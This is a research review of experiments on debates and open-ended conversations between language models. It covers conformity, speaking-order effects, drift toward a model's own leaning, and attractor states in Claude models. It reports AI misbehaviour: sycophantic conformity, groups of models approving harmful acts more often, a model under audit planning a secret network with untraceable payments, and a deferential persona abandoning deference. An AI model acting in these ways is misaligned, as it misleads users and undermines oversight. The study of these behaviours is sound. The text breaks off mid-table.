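Eight human experts read excerpts from 170 debates that had deteriorated. The most common fault was lack of progress, which they found in 35 percent of the excerpts. The agents agreed on a solution, repeated one another, and then made small changes that damaged it. The experts found low-quality feedback in 26 percent and a lack of clarity in 25 percent. In 21 percent the agents failed to stick to the task, a category that includes going off topic and ignoring instructions. The experts found none of the listed faults in 17 percent.

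These debates also show that an observer can learn very little from agents' agreement if they almost always agree, whether they are right or wrong. In 99 percent of the debates, the agents first agreed within two turns. But on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, half the debates had a wrong solution in all seven turns.

Becker and colleagues then tried to repair the debates. On MMLU-Pro, 49 of 373 debates deteriorated at some point. Regenerating a bad turn reduced this to 36, and having a fourth agent give advice reduced it to 40. Both figures depend on using the answer key to find the bad turns. Without the key, another copy of the model had to find them. It caught 57 percent of them, but only 15 percent of its alarms were correct. This detector was still useful, because a false alarm usually adds only some extra computation. Combined with regeneration, it reduced the loss of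 accuracy over seven turns from 4.7 points to 2.6.

### When debate beats a vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give an exact formula for the difference between debate and a vote on the first answers. Questions fall into three groups. The vote gets a share *V* right, a share *H* wrong although at least one agent has the right answer, and a share *N* wrong because no agent has it. Suppose debate rescues a fraction *R* of the questions in *H*, solves a fraction *I* of those in *N*, and spoils a fraction *L* of those in *V*. Then

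gain = *H* × *R* + *N* × *I* − *V* × *L*.

An accurate vote is hard for debate to improve on because few wrong answers are left to correct and many right answers could be changed to wrong ones. For example, if the vote is right on 70 percent of questions and the remaining 30 percent divides equally between *H* and *N*, a debate that corrects 40 percent of *H* and 5 percent of *N* but makes 5 percent of *V* wrong gains 6.0 + 0.75 − 3.5 = 3.25 percentage points. If it makes 10 percent of *V* wrong instead, it loses 0.25 points.

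Zhao and colleagues tried to raise *H* by choosing agents that make different mistakes. They created a pool of agents by adding small random changes to a model's weights, then picked four that complemented one another. One version used known answers to choose the agents, and the other used only agreement within the pool. The table shows average accuracy in percent over eight sets of questions. The vote used 20 answers to match the computing budget of the debates.

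| Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Agents chosen without known answers | Agents chosen with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 58.2 | 60.1 | 61.5 | 62.6 |

Even ordinary debate beat the vote here. For Qwen3-4B, nearly four fifths of that advantage came from 60 questions about morality, on which accuracy rose from 30 to 50 percent. On the same questions, OLMo-3-7B fell from 25 to 23 percent. Choosing complementary agents had a smaller but steadier effect, improving on ordinary debate by an average of one to two points over five runs with different random seeds.

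The benefit of debate came in the early rounds. In one test with four Qwen agents, at least one agent began with the right answer on 84 percent of questions, while their vote was right on 72 percent. After five rounds, both figures were 76 percent. Some correct minority answers had won the vote during the debate, but the agents had abandoned others. The vote was now right whenever any agent was, so more rounds could improve the result only if an agent found a right answer that none of them still held.

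Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to reasons. They took correct and incorrect arguments of equal length, removed any mention of the answers, and showed them to an agent one at a time. The agent favored the right answer more after reading the correct argument than after reading the incorrect one. This is good evidence that agents do more than count votes. But an agent that believed every argument it read would show the same pattern, so the test doesn't establish that agents can tell good arguments from bad ones.

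Training can improve this ability. Liu and colleagues gave models pairs of their own solutions to mathematics problems, usually conflicting ones, and rewarded them for reaching the correct answer. After this training, one round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B raised average accuracy from 56.7 percent in the vote to 61.6 percent after debate. With ordinary training on the same problems, debate lowered accuracy from 54.2 to 53.6 percent. On three of the four benchmarks, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined, with or without the special training.

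Zhu and colleagues combined varied starting answers with training in how to state and use confidence. Their method beat a five-agent vote on all eight question sets for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. Varied starting answers alone beat the vote in 11 of the 16 comparisons, although this method drew ten answers per question and the vote only five. The value of stated confidence is less certain. On GPQA, which neither model saw in training, the full method raised Llama's accuracy from 29.0 to 35.2 percent, but a version that trained the model to choose among answers without rewarding well-calibrated confidence reached 35.0 percent.

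Another approach is to debate only when necessary. Yoa and colleagues had one lead agent answer first and consult others, one at a time, only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggested uncertainty. These probabilities were informative, since the most confident answers were right 86 percent of the time and the least confident 51 percent. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0 percent alone, 86.4 percent with a vote of seven, 74.8 percent in an ordinary debate among three, and 87.2 percent with selective consultation, which used less than a tenth as much text as the debate. With GPT-4.1 mini on harder mathematics problems, however, ordinary debate scored higher than the vote, at 86.4 percent against 84.7, and selective consultation scored 86.6.

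Better models may benefit more from debate. Zhao and colleagues found no gain for Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain for the newer Qwen3-4B under the same procedure. Larger models also conformed less in BenchForm. Weng and colleagues measured how often a model kept its correct answers both when a previously reliable group was wrong and when a previously unreliable group was right. This rate was 20 percent for Qwen2-7B and 58 percent for Qwen2-72B. The best models of December 2026 are far stronger than any in these experiments and may be much better at finding the flaw in a popular argument. They also make fewer mistakes on such benchmarks, so debate has fewer to correct.

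### Questions without an answer key

The failures of debate probably carry over to questions of value, because none of them depends on there being a known answer. An agent can follow a majority, trust a group because of its record or spoil a good answer with needless revisions on any subject. Agents may even give in more easily on moral questions, where they can't redo a calculation to show that they are right. But training may have given a model firm moral views that it defends more stubbornly than its arithmetic. The accuracy results can't show which effect is stronger.

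The remedies carry over less well, because those that rely on training need correct answers, and there is limited evidence that the training transfers to other subjects. The confidence training did help on two benchmarks that the models had not seen in training, but both consisted of science questions with definite answers. When an agent is 90 percent confident in its calculations, a researcher can check whether nine out of ten are right, but there is no such check when it is 90 percent confident that humanity should hand over its future.

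Other remedies can be used without an answer key, such as starting a succession debate from deliberately varied positions, consulting more agents when the first is uncertain, or asking another model to flag bad turns. But without a key, we lack a way to measure whether they help. Becker and colleagues needed the answers to determine that 85 percent of their detector's alarms were false. In a debate about succession, the same detector might flag a newly raised moral objection as a departure from the task, and its error rate would be unknown.

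The success of voting doesn't carry over to a question like AI succession either, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. If a thousand copies of a model vote separately on that question, they avoid the errors that debate introduces, but the result is only a precise estimate of how often that model answers yes.

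## Debate experiments on moral and political questions

Even without an answer key, researchers can check whether agents' answers to moral questions depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the speaking order, the wording of the question or the model's training data. A debater has learned something about morality if it changes its view because of a consideration it had missed or underrated, but a change that depends on the speaking order probably has some other cause.

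### Approving of harm in groups

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models dilemmas in which harming somebody would benefit more people, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. The models were GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma3-27B and three Qwen models (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B and QwQ). In the solo condition, an agent reasoned alone and rated how acceptable the act was on a 1–7 scale. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a shared judgment. Each agent then wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating.

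Groups approved of the harmful acts more than solo agents did. The overall shift was 0.31 on the logit scale, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.36. If solo agents rated an act 5 or higher in 40 percent of cases, agents in groups would do so in about 48 percent. For personal dilemmas, in which the agent would harm somebody directly, the shift was 0.59, which would raise the 40 percent to about 55. There was no significant shift for impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person and saves several. All six models shifted in the same direction, although GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

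Human groups also become more utilitarian, meaning more willing to break a moral rule when doing so benefits more people. Keshmirian and colleagues cite an experiment by Rokosz and colleagues that tested whether this happens because groups care more about consequences, care less about rules, or are less reluctant to act. It used several versions of each dilemma, varying whether acting had the best consequences and whether it broke a rule. People who care more about consequences will approve of acting more often when it helps and less often when it doesn't, while people who are only less reluctant to act will approve of it more often in every version. The experiment found that only concern for consequences increased in groups.

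Taken together, the six models appear to resemble the human groups. Their approval increased significantly only for acts that had the best consequences and broke no rule. Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, though greater respect for rules or greater readiness to act would also produce this increase. The individual models also differed. GPT-4.1's approval of breaking a rule increased when this had the best outcome. QwQ favored the best outcome whether or not it required breaking a rule. Llama-3.3's approval increased even for some decisions with the worst outcomes.

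On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models became more willing to endorse harming someone as a means to a good end. The paper also attributes part of the shift to greater impartiality (giving strangers the same weight as friends and family), but the evidence for this is weaker. The estimates for individual models don't support it, since none shows a significant increase in impartiality and three show a significant decrease.

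A utilitarian might say the groups learned something. Pushing a person and flipping a switch can have the same consequences, and if the models began by judging the push more harshly, the groups moved toward treating the two alike. But someone who thinks people have a right not to be pushed would call the same shift a loss. Llama-3.3's increased approval of the worst outcomes is hard to call learning on either view.

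The design can't show whether exchanging reasons caused the shift, because agents in the group condition also wrote much more text and were instructed to seek a shared judgment. An agent that reconsidered its own answer six times would be a useful comparison. Keshmirian and colleagues examined the arguments for features that predict the shift in people, such as a focus on harm, emotional language and abstraction. None of these explained the shift in the models, so it remains unclear what in the discussions caused it.

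Replacing humanity with happier or more capable successors would also trade a harm for a supposedly larger benefit, but groups of agents might not favor it more than single agents do. Such a replacement looks more like an impersonal dilemma than a personal one, and the groups didn't shift on impersonal dilemmas.

### Who speaks first

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate everyday moral conflicts in pairs. The conflicts came from a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault, and the study used the 1,000 posts on which human commenters disagreed most. The models chose among five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information.

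In the simultaneous format, each model gave a verdict before seeing the other's. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. The table gives percentages of all 1,000 posts.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Changed their first verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 33.9 | Claude 28.2, GPT 3.1 | 9.4 |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 | 11.5 |
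| GPT and Gemini | 46.4 | GPT 0.6, Gemini 41.2 | 17.4 |

GPT almost never changed its verdict. When it disagreed with Gemini, Gemini changed its verdict in 89 percent of cases and GPT in about 1 percent. GPT was also the most lenient of the three, finding the poster blameless in about 80 percent of its first verdicts, compared with 56 percent for Claude and 51 percent for Gemini. When GPT and another model resolved a disagreement, they probably settled on GPT's verdict in most cases. The experiment does not show that GPT was the best judge of such conflicts, so settling on its verdict was not necessarily a good result.

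GPT behaved very differently in the sequential format, where the second model read the first model's verdict before giving its own. The two models agreed within one round on nearly 90 percent of posts when Claude spoke first, but on only about 40 percent when GPT spoke first. When neither had seen the other's answer, they agreed on 66 percent. GPT apparently adopted many of Claude's verdicts, while Claude disagreed with GPT more often after reading its explanation than when it answered independently.

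Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted one statistical model to the data from all their experiments. For each debater, it estimates how much the odds of giving a verdict rise if the debater gave that verdict in the previous round, and how much they rise for each earlier speaker in the current round who gave it.

| Model | Its own previous verdict multiplies the odds by | Each earlier speaker in the round multiplies the odds by |
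|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 8.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT, answering alone, would choose "not at fault" 75 percent of the time, or with odds of 3 to 1 over "at fault". If one earlier speaker says "at fault", the odds become 3 to 8.68, and GPT chooses "not at fault" only 26 percent of the time. The same speaker would lower Claude's figure from 75 to 74 percent.

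GPT was therefore the model least likely to change its verdict in one format and the most likely to adopt another model's in the other. It tended to keep a verdict once it had given one, but to adopt another model's if it read that first. When all three models took turns, they agreed on almost every post, but the verdict depended on their order. With GPT first and Claude last, more than 70 percent of the verdicts cleared the poster. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

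These order effects are evidence against moral learning, at least for GPT. GPT read Claude's reasons in both formats, but it usually went along with them before it had committed to a position and almost always rejected them afterward, so the merits of the reasons can't explain the difference.

Other evidence looks more like learning. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, list the values that each explanation appealed to, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. The overlap between two models' values rose by 30 to 60 percent when they disagreed at first but later agreed, compared with only 6 to 17 percent when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's emphasis on autonomy and personal boundaries when they changed their verdicts. An agent persuaded by a value would do this, but so would an agent that switched for another reason and then had to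 justify its new verdict. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the values shift before the verdict does.

The default instructions told the models that the correct verdict was the first priority. When new instructions gave consensus more weight, GPT changed its verdict five times as often when debating Claude and eighteen times as often when debating Gemini. The share of posts on which GPT and Claude agreed rose only from 90.6 to 93.8 percent, partly because models that answer simultaneously can swap positions and still disagree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, so the results for individual posts may be due to chance. They also caution that newer models may behave differently.

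### A two-state model of agreement

If agents sometimes agree and then disagree again, the result of a vote depends partly on when the debate ends. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, studied how agreement develops over ten rounds between two copies of one model with opposing personas. They used Ministral-3-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and ran some tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each scenario offered two options. In some, a manager's goals conflicted with avoiding harm to others. Some concerned whether an AI should seek wealth, and others came from international opinion surveys.

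Simhi and colleagues ignore what the agents say and record only whether they choose the same option. Let *p*(*t*) be the share of conversations in which the agents agree after *t* rounds of discussion. In each round, an agreeing pair falls out with probability *a*, and a disagreeing pair comes to agree with probability *b*. The pairs that agree in the next round are those that stay in agreement plus those that newly reach it:

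*p*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *a*) *p*(*t*) + *b* (1 − *p*(*t*)) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) *p*(*t*).

The share stops changing when as many pairs fall out as come to agree. If π is the share at that point, then *a*π = *b*(1 − π), which gives

π = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Subtracting π from both sides of the first equation gives *p*(*t* + 1) − π = λ(*p*(*t*) − π), where λ = 1 − *a* − *b*. Each round therefore multiplies the remaining distance from π by λ. Simhi and colleagues analyzed only conversations that began with disagreement, so *p*(0) = 0 and

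*p*(*t*) = π(1 − λᵗ).

Suppose, for illustration, that in each round an agreeing pair has a 5 percent chance of coming to disagree and a disagreeing pair has a 25 percent chance of coming to agree. Then *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.25, π = 0.25/0.30 ≈ 0.83 and λ = 0.70. The share of pairs in agreement is 25 percent after one round, 69 percent after five, 81 percent after ten and 83 percent after 1,000.

No pair agrees or disagrees permanently in this model. An agreement lasts 20 rounds on average and a disagreement lasts four, so a pair would start disagreeing about 42 times over 1,000 rounds. The pair would have an 83 percent chance of being in agreement at a random late round, whatever the two had said in the opening rounds.

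The model fits the real conversations fairly well. Its predictions of the share in agreement were off by 7.1 percentage points on average. Assuming the same share in every round gave an error of 12.2 points, and a more complex model that used the previous two rounds gave 6.3. By the end, about 82 percent of Ministral's initially disagreeing pairs agreed, compared with 78 percent of Gemini's, 75 percent of Qwen's and only 39 percent of Gemma's.

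However, very different conversations can produce the same curve. Suppose that 17 percent of pairs can never agree, while each of the others has a 30 percent chance of agreeing in each round until it does, and never disagrees again. The share in agreement is again 0.83 × (1 − 0.70ᵗ). Simhi and colleagues estimated *a* and *b* by counting actual changes from one round to the next, so they would notice if pairs returned to disagreement. They still assume that all pairs on a given set of questions have the same *a* and *b*, which may be false for Gemma, many of whose pairs never agreed. Ten rounds are also too few to show what happens after 1,000.

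The model doesn't include what the agents agree on, so two agents that both come to oppose AI succession count the same as two that both come to support it. It therefore can't show whether agreement tends toward better answers, or even toward one particular answer.

The instructions probably affected how fast the agents agreed. They called revising one's view in response to strong arguments "natural and good" and told the agents not to repeat arguments. So an agent whose best objection had gone unanswered had to find a new one or give in.

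One published conversation also shows that an agent's recorded answer can change without a change in its view. Two copies of Ministral discussed whether an AI should charge nothing or at least $200 an hour for solving world hunger. The first agent's persona valued its own resources, and the second's deferred to human control. In its opening reply, the second agent argued that charging would be far more likely to end hunger, but chose "nothing". In the next round, the first agent also argued for charging but chose "nothing", while the second switched to charging. Both agents had argued for charging from the start, so the discussion had little room to change their views. By the fourth set of replies, the second agent had written, despite its deferential persona, that charging nothing "isn't humility; it's surrender", and both agents chose charging.

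### Stated and internal agreement

Simhi and colleagues also recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text and uses to choose the next token. They recorded them when an agent committed to one of the two options. They then trained a simple classifier on these activations to separate replies that agreed with the partner from replies that disagreed. The classifier gave each reply a score for internal agreement.

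In a single conversation, the score was very noisy and changed direction in more than half the rounds on average. Averaged over many conversations, it mostly rose along with stated agreement, roughly following a power law:

average score ≈ α*p*(*t*)^γ + β.

The exponent γ was above 1 for every model and set of questions, although the fit was poor in four of the fifteen cases. An exponent above 1 means that the internal score rises slowly at first. With γ = 2, for example, when half the pairs state that they agree, the average score has risen only a quarter of the way to its value at full agreement.

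In a second test, Simhi and colleagues compared the scores of agents that had just switched to their partner's answer with scores from conversations in which the two copies had agreed from the start. The scores differed clearly in the round of the switch and became more alike over the next three rounds, but a difference remained. Qwen and Gemma also used more hedging phrases, such as "I'm not sure", in those three rounds. The models thus stated agreement before their internal representations fully reflected it.

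The score measures agreement with a partner, not belief in an answer, so it doesn't establish that the agents gave in first and only later came to believe what they had said. That order would count against moral learning, since an agent that learns should be convinced before it announces its new view. The comparison conversations also contained no dispute, whereas an agent that had just switched still had its old arguments in its context, so its activations might differ even if the new argument had convinced it. A person who has just changed their mind for good reasons may also hedge for a while.

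Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for causation. A better comparison would give some agents a strong argument and others a weak one, then check whether the internal score catches up sooner after the strong one.

### Drift toward the model's own leaning

Opposing personas don't always produce opposing views. In Simhi's experiments with Ministral and Qwen, the two copies did not disagree at the start in more than half of the scenarios, despite their personas. Other experiments suggest that even when a persona works at first, debate can weaken its effect.

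In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. After each round, the agents privately rated how serious the problem was on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers included a third participant, whose only instruction was "You are an American", to indicate the model's own leaning. They used GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, all very weak by current standards.

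The third participant kept its position, and the partisans moved toward it, mostly in the first round. If it leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side moved the most. The partisans moved in the same direction when the third participant was absent, so its persuasiveness may not explain the shift. Republican agents became more moderate even when they talked only to other Republicans, whereas people who talk only to those who share their views often become more extreme.

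In the most informative test, Taubenfeld and colleagues had a partisan agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each and trained Mistral on the answers. They then reran the debates with the original personas, and the agents moved toward the model's new leaning. The topics and assigned roles hadn't changed, so the training must have shifted where the debaters ended up.

Later work mostly confirms the pattern. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Republican agents moved toward the center while Democratic and neutral agents changed little. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated the possible causes. They had pairs of agents discuss twelve statements for five rounds, on topics from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi, and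 measured agreement on a scale from −2 to +2. Leaving out a term for how much each influence fades over time, their equation for the average change in agent *i*'s opinion *x*ᵢ is

Δ*x*ᵢ = α(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) + β₁(*m* − *x*ᵢ) + β₂(2 − *x*ᵢ) + β₃(*x*₁(0) − *x*ᵢ).

The first term pulls an agent's opinion toward its partner's opinion, *x*ⱼ. The second pulls it toward the model's own position on the topic, *m*. The third represents a tendency to agree with any statement, which pulls the opinion toward the top of the scale. The fourth applies only to the agent that speaks second, and pulls its opinion toward the first speaker's opening opinion.

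Brockers and colleagues also presented each statement in a negated form to tell the second and third pulls apart. A model that believes AI is dangerous should agree with "AI is dangerous" and disagree with "AI is not dangerous", whereas a model that agrees with everything will agree with both. Suppose agents end up at +1.5 on the first statement and −0.5 on the second. Without a tendency to agree, the two scores should be equal and opposite. The agents therefore lean roughly 1.0 toward the view that AI is dangerous, and their tendency to agree adds roughly 0.5 to both scores.

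In most of the six models tested, the strongest influence was the model's own position, which largely matched its answer when asked alone. The partner's opinion came second. The tendency to agree and the pull of the first speaker were usually weaker and varied a lot between models. Opinions changed mainly in the first one or two rounds. Agents converged in every model except Grok 4.1 Fast, where they stayed about as far apart as they had started. When Brockers and colleagues trained Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, including misinformation, the end point of its debates shifted toward the views in those messages.

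*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) says that most research on such drift remains qualitative and rarely fits formal models to the agents' opinions. Brockers and colleagues did fit a formal model, but they tested mainly small language models and not the strongest ones of their time.

Drift toward the model's own position isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent told to deny that vaccinations are necessary for public health is right to abandon that role, and the model's position may be better informed than the persona's. But agents in these debates mostly returned to what the model would have answered without any discussion, so even when that answer was good, the debate wasn't needed to reach it. Training on misinformation also changed the positions agents ended on, which shows that debate doesn't reliably correct a bad leaning.

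### Selective agreement or sycophancy?

A group of researchers in Pisa changed their explanation of why agents converge. In February 2025, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) named agreeableness and sycophancy as the two main characteristics of their agents in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*. By August, they had published the work as *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), which concludes that agents converge because they accept some opinions much more readily than others.

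The simulation had 140 agents, all running the same model, either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B. They discussed the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after its crew has replaced every part. Some populations discussed the statement that the ship is still the same, and others the statement that it is completely different. Each agent held one of seven opinions on the statement, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In every round, the software drew 140 random pairs. One agent in each pair argued for its opinion, and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument and could move one step along the scale.

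In a revised manuscript, Cau and colleagues report that Mistral agents accepted an argument more than 60 percent of the time when their partner agreed with the statement being debated more than they did, but as little as 20 percent of the time when the partner agreed with it less. Llama agents were more even-handed but also leaned toward partners who were more favorable to the statement. The asymmetry is fairly good evidence that the Mistral agents weren't simply sycophantic, because sycophantic agents should follow their partners in both directions.

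Cau and colleagues offer a second, weaker argument. They simulated agents that always accept their partner's opinion and found that most ended in strong disagreement, unlike the real agents. But moving one step toward the partner favors neither end of the scale, so agents whose opinions start evenly spread should gather near the middle. Some other feature of the simulation must have pushed them to one end, so we can learn little about sycophancy from the comparison.

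Part of the dispute is about terminology. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tests for sycophancy with three simulated users, one who agrees with a claim, one who disagrees and one who is neutral. A verdict that stays the same for all three counts as the model's own opinion, while one that changes to match the user counts as sycophancy. Mistral's agents mostly resisted partners who disagreed with the statement, but they were very receptive to the statement itself. Brockers and colleagues would call this a tendency to agree. It is related to sycophancy, since the agents defer to whoever worded the question, but more skeptical partners would do less to correct it than they would to correct sycophancy.

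Selective agreement could be a form of moral or philosophical learning if the agents selected the better arguments. Cau and colleagues used a classifier to detect logical fallacies and found them in about 20 percent of the arguments. Agents changed position after hearing a fallacious argument in 54 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the setting. These figures would show poor judgment only if sound arguments did not change the agents' positions noticeably more often.

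The opposite wordings are a better test. When starting opinions were evenly spread, Mistral agents mostly came to agree with whichever statement they were given, that the ship was the same or that it was completely different. Llama agents came to agree that it was the same and mildly disagreed that it was different, which is consistent. Mistral's two conclusions contradict each other, so the puzzle itself can't explain the consensus in at least one of the two Mistral populations. Agents like these could agree that AI should succeed humanity if given that statement, and that humanity should keep its place if given that one instead.

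## Conversations between two models with no set task

When a debate has a topic and assigned roles, it is hard to tell how much of the drift comes from the task and how much from the models. Researchers can remove the task by connecting two copies of a model and telling them to do whatever they like.

### Spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic described the best-known test of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic connected two copies of the model, gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and let them talk for 30 turns. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked and praised each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words,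 and many messages contained only a few emoji or blank space.

The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations that Anthropic analyzed, an average of about 96 times in each. "Eternal" and "dance" appeared in at least 99 percent. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5 percent, and one conversation accounted for 2,725 of its uses, about nine tenths of the total.

Anthropic reported philosophical discussion in 90 to 100 percent of conversations, but wrote only that "most" had turned to spiritual themes by turn 30. Later accounts often exaggerate these results. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, an online post, puts the share of conversations that reached spiritual bliss at about 100 percent, and Ko and Geiping put it above 90 percent.

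Because all 200 conversations began with similar prompts, they are weak evidence that many different starting points lead to the same state. Anthropic's safety tests are better evidence, because in those the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. It still reached the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions. In one of them, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behavior, and the model began by planning a secret network with untraceable payments and ended by writing Buddhist phrases about a "gateless gate". Most of the interactions did not reach the state, however, so having a task seems to give considerable protection, at least for 50 turns.

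In another version, Anthropic let the copies end the conversation whenever they liked, which they did after about seven turns on average. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual phase. The thanks may therefore have been partly an ordinary goodbye, and the emoji and silence may appear because the two agents have finished talking but have to keep replying. A debate fixed at 1,000 rounds also requires models to keep replying after they have finished.

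Anthropic showed the transcripts to Claude Opus 4 and asked what it made of them. It expressed wonder and concluded that such conversations ought to continue. This is poor evidence that the conversations were valuable, since the same training produced both the conversations and the model judging them. A model's review of a succession debate among its own copies would be poor evidence for the same reason.

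### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The nine Claude models it covered differed most clearly in what they talked about. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50 percent). Opus 4.6 most often discussed how far the exchange was a performance (46 percent), and Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty (50 percent).

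The topic probably changed less than it appears from these figures. Mythos Preview was mostly uncertain about its own experience. It typically opened by asking the other copy what its experience was like, much as Claude Opus 4 had. With broader categories, both models' conversations might count as about consciousness.

The way conversations ended also changed between models. With Claude Opus 4.1, 32 percent ended in long exchanges of cosmic affirmations and symbols, but Anthropic saw no such endings in Claude 4.5 or later models. Copies of Sonnet 4.6 usually ended by sending each other single emoji (66 percent), as did copies of Opus 4.6 (57 percent). With Mythos Preview, 55 percent of conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies could not end the conversation. In one published example, the copies questioned whether each other's uncertainty was sincere, wrote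 a sonnet together and agreed to stop, but then kept exchanging goodbyes and emoji.

In some conversations, the copies began by inventing a small task or question to work on, but they lost this structure within a few turns. Anthropic observed that all the models lacked direction when nobody gave them a goal. Changes between generations therefore seem to have affected what the models got stuck on more than whether they got stuck. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no section on this test, and neither does its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

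### Informal tests

The information two copies of a model have about each other affects how they begin a conversation. In Anthropic's published examples, the copies mentioned in their first messages that they were talking to another AI. Two AI systems with no set task might naturally discuss being AI systems, so their discussion of consciousness needs less explanation than the blissful endings.

*Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes a test in which some pairs began by arguing over identity, each copy insisting that only one of them could be Claude. Other pairs quickly accepted that they were both AIs and addressed the person who had set up the conversation. One of these pairs ended up repeating "hi" to each other, which they treated as a message to that person. Regardless of how a pair resolved the dispute, the conversation then settled into one of a few patterns and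 stayed there.

Users of the online forum LessWrong have run similar tests on models from other developers. *Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026), cited by Ko and Geiping, found that conversations with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, ended in several distinct clusters, and that the opening text predicted which one a conversation would reach. A model can thus have more than one attractor state, and which one it reaches depends on the opening, much as the opening share of yes votes decided the outcome in the simple model of a group with a strong pull.

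Tests like these are easy to get wrong. wyatt_walls questioned whether the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in one published set of conversations had really received only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", since they seemed to know immediately that they were both AIs. If their instructions had told them this, part of the pattern the test was meant to discover would have come from the setup. In another of these conversations, a copy claimed to be the facilitator. wyatt_walls doubted that this was an attractor state, because the copy had begun its reply with a line, written as if by a human, declaring the conversation finished. The claim might just have resulted from a formatting error.

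### How far models pull each other

Ko and Geiping's study (June 2026) gives more precise measurements. Its debates had set topics, such as school uniforms, the death penalty and space colonization, but they measured where the conversations settled rather than who won. As described earlier, debates between copies of one model ended in a region characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping then had different models debate each other to see whether either would move toward the other's region.

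For a given topic, let *a* and *b* be the final replies of models A and B when each debates itself. Let *a*′ and *b*′ be their final replies when they debate each other. Each letter stands for the reply's embedding, which one can treat as a point in space. The contraction is the fraction by which the distance between the models shrinks when they debate each other:

contraction = 1 − |*a*′ − *b*′| / |*a* − *b*|.

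The pull on A measures how far A has moved toward B's usual final reply:

pull on A = (*a*′ − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|².

A pull of 0 on A means A has not moved toward B, and a pull of 1 means it has moved all the way. The dominance of A over B is the pull on B minus the pull on A.

Suppose the replies lie on a line, with A's usual reply at 0 and B's at 10. When the two debate, A ends at 2 and B at 5. The pull is 0.2 on A and 0.5 on B, so A has a dominance of 0.3. The distance between them has shrunk from 10 to 3, a contraction of 70 percent.

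Across 17 pairings, the mean contraction was 23.6 percent. It ranged from −1.3 percent for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly farther apart than usual, to 68.0 percent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Ko and Geiping computed the contraction for each topic, then averaged the results. When they averaged the replies across topics first, the contraction rose to 44.0 percent, and the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 pairings. They rightly preferred the calculation by topic, since averaging the replies first hides differences between individual debates.

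Some of the contraction may occur simply because both final replies come from the same conversation. Suppose a debate about school uniforms ends on cost when GPT debates itself and on bullying when Gemini does. If the two debate each other, both final replies will probably be about the same issue, which would bring the replies closer together even if neither model had changed its style or opinion.

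The table shows the average pull on each model and how strongly Claude Haiku dominated it.

| Model | Average pull on it | Claude Haiku's dominance over it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | not paired |
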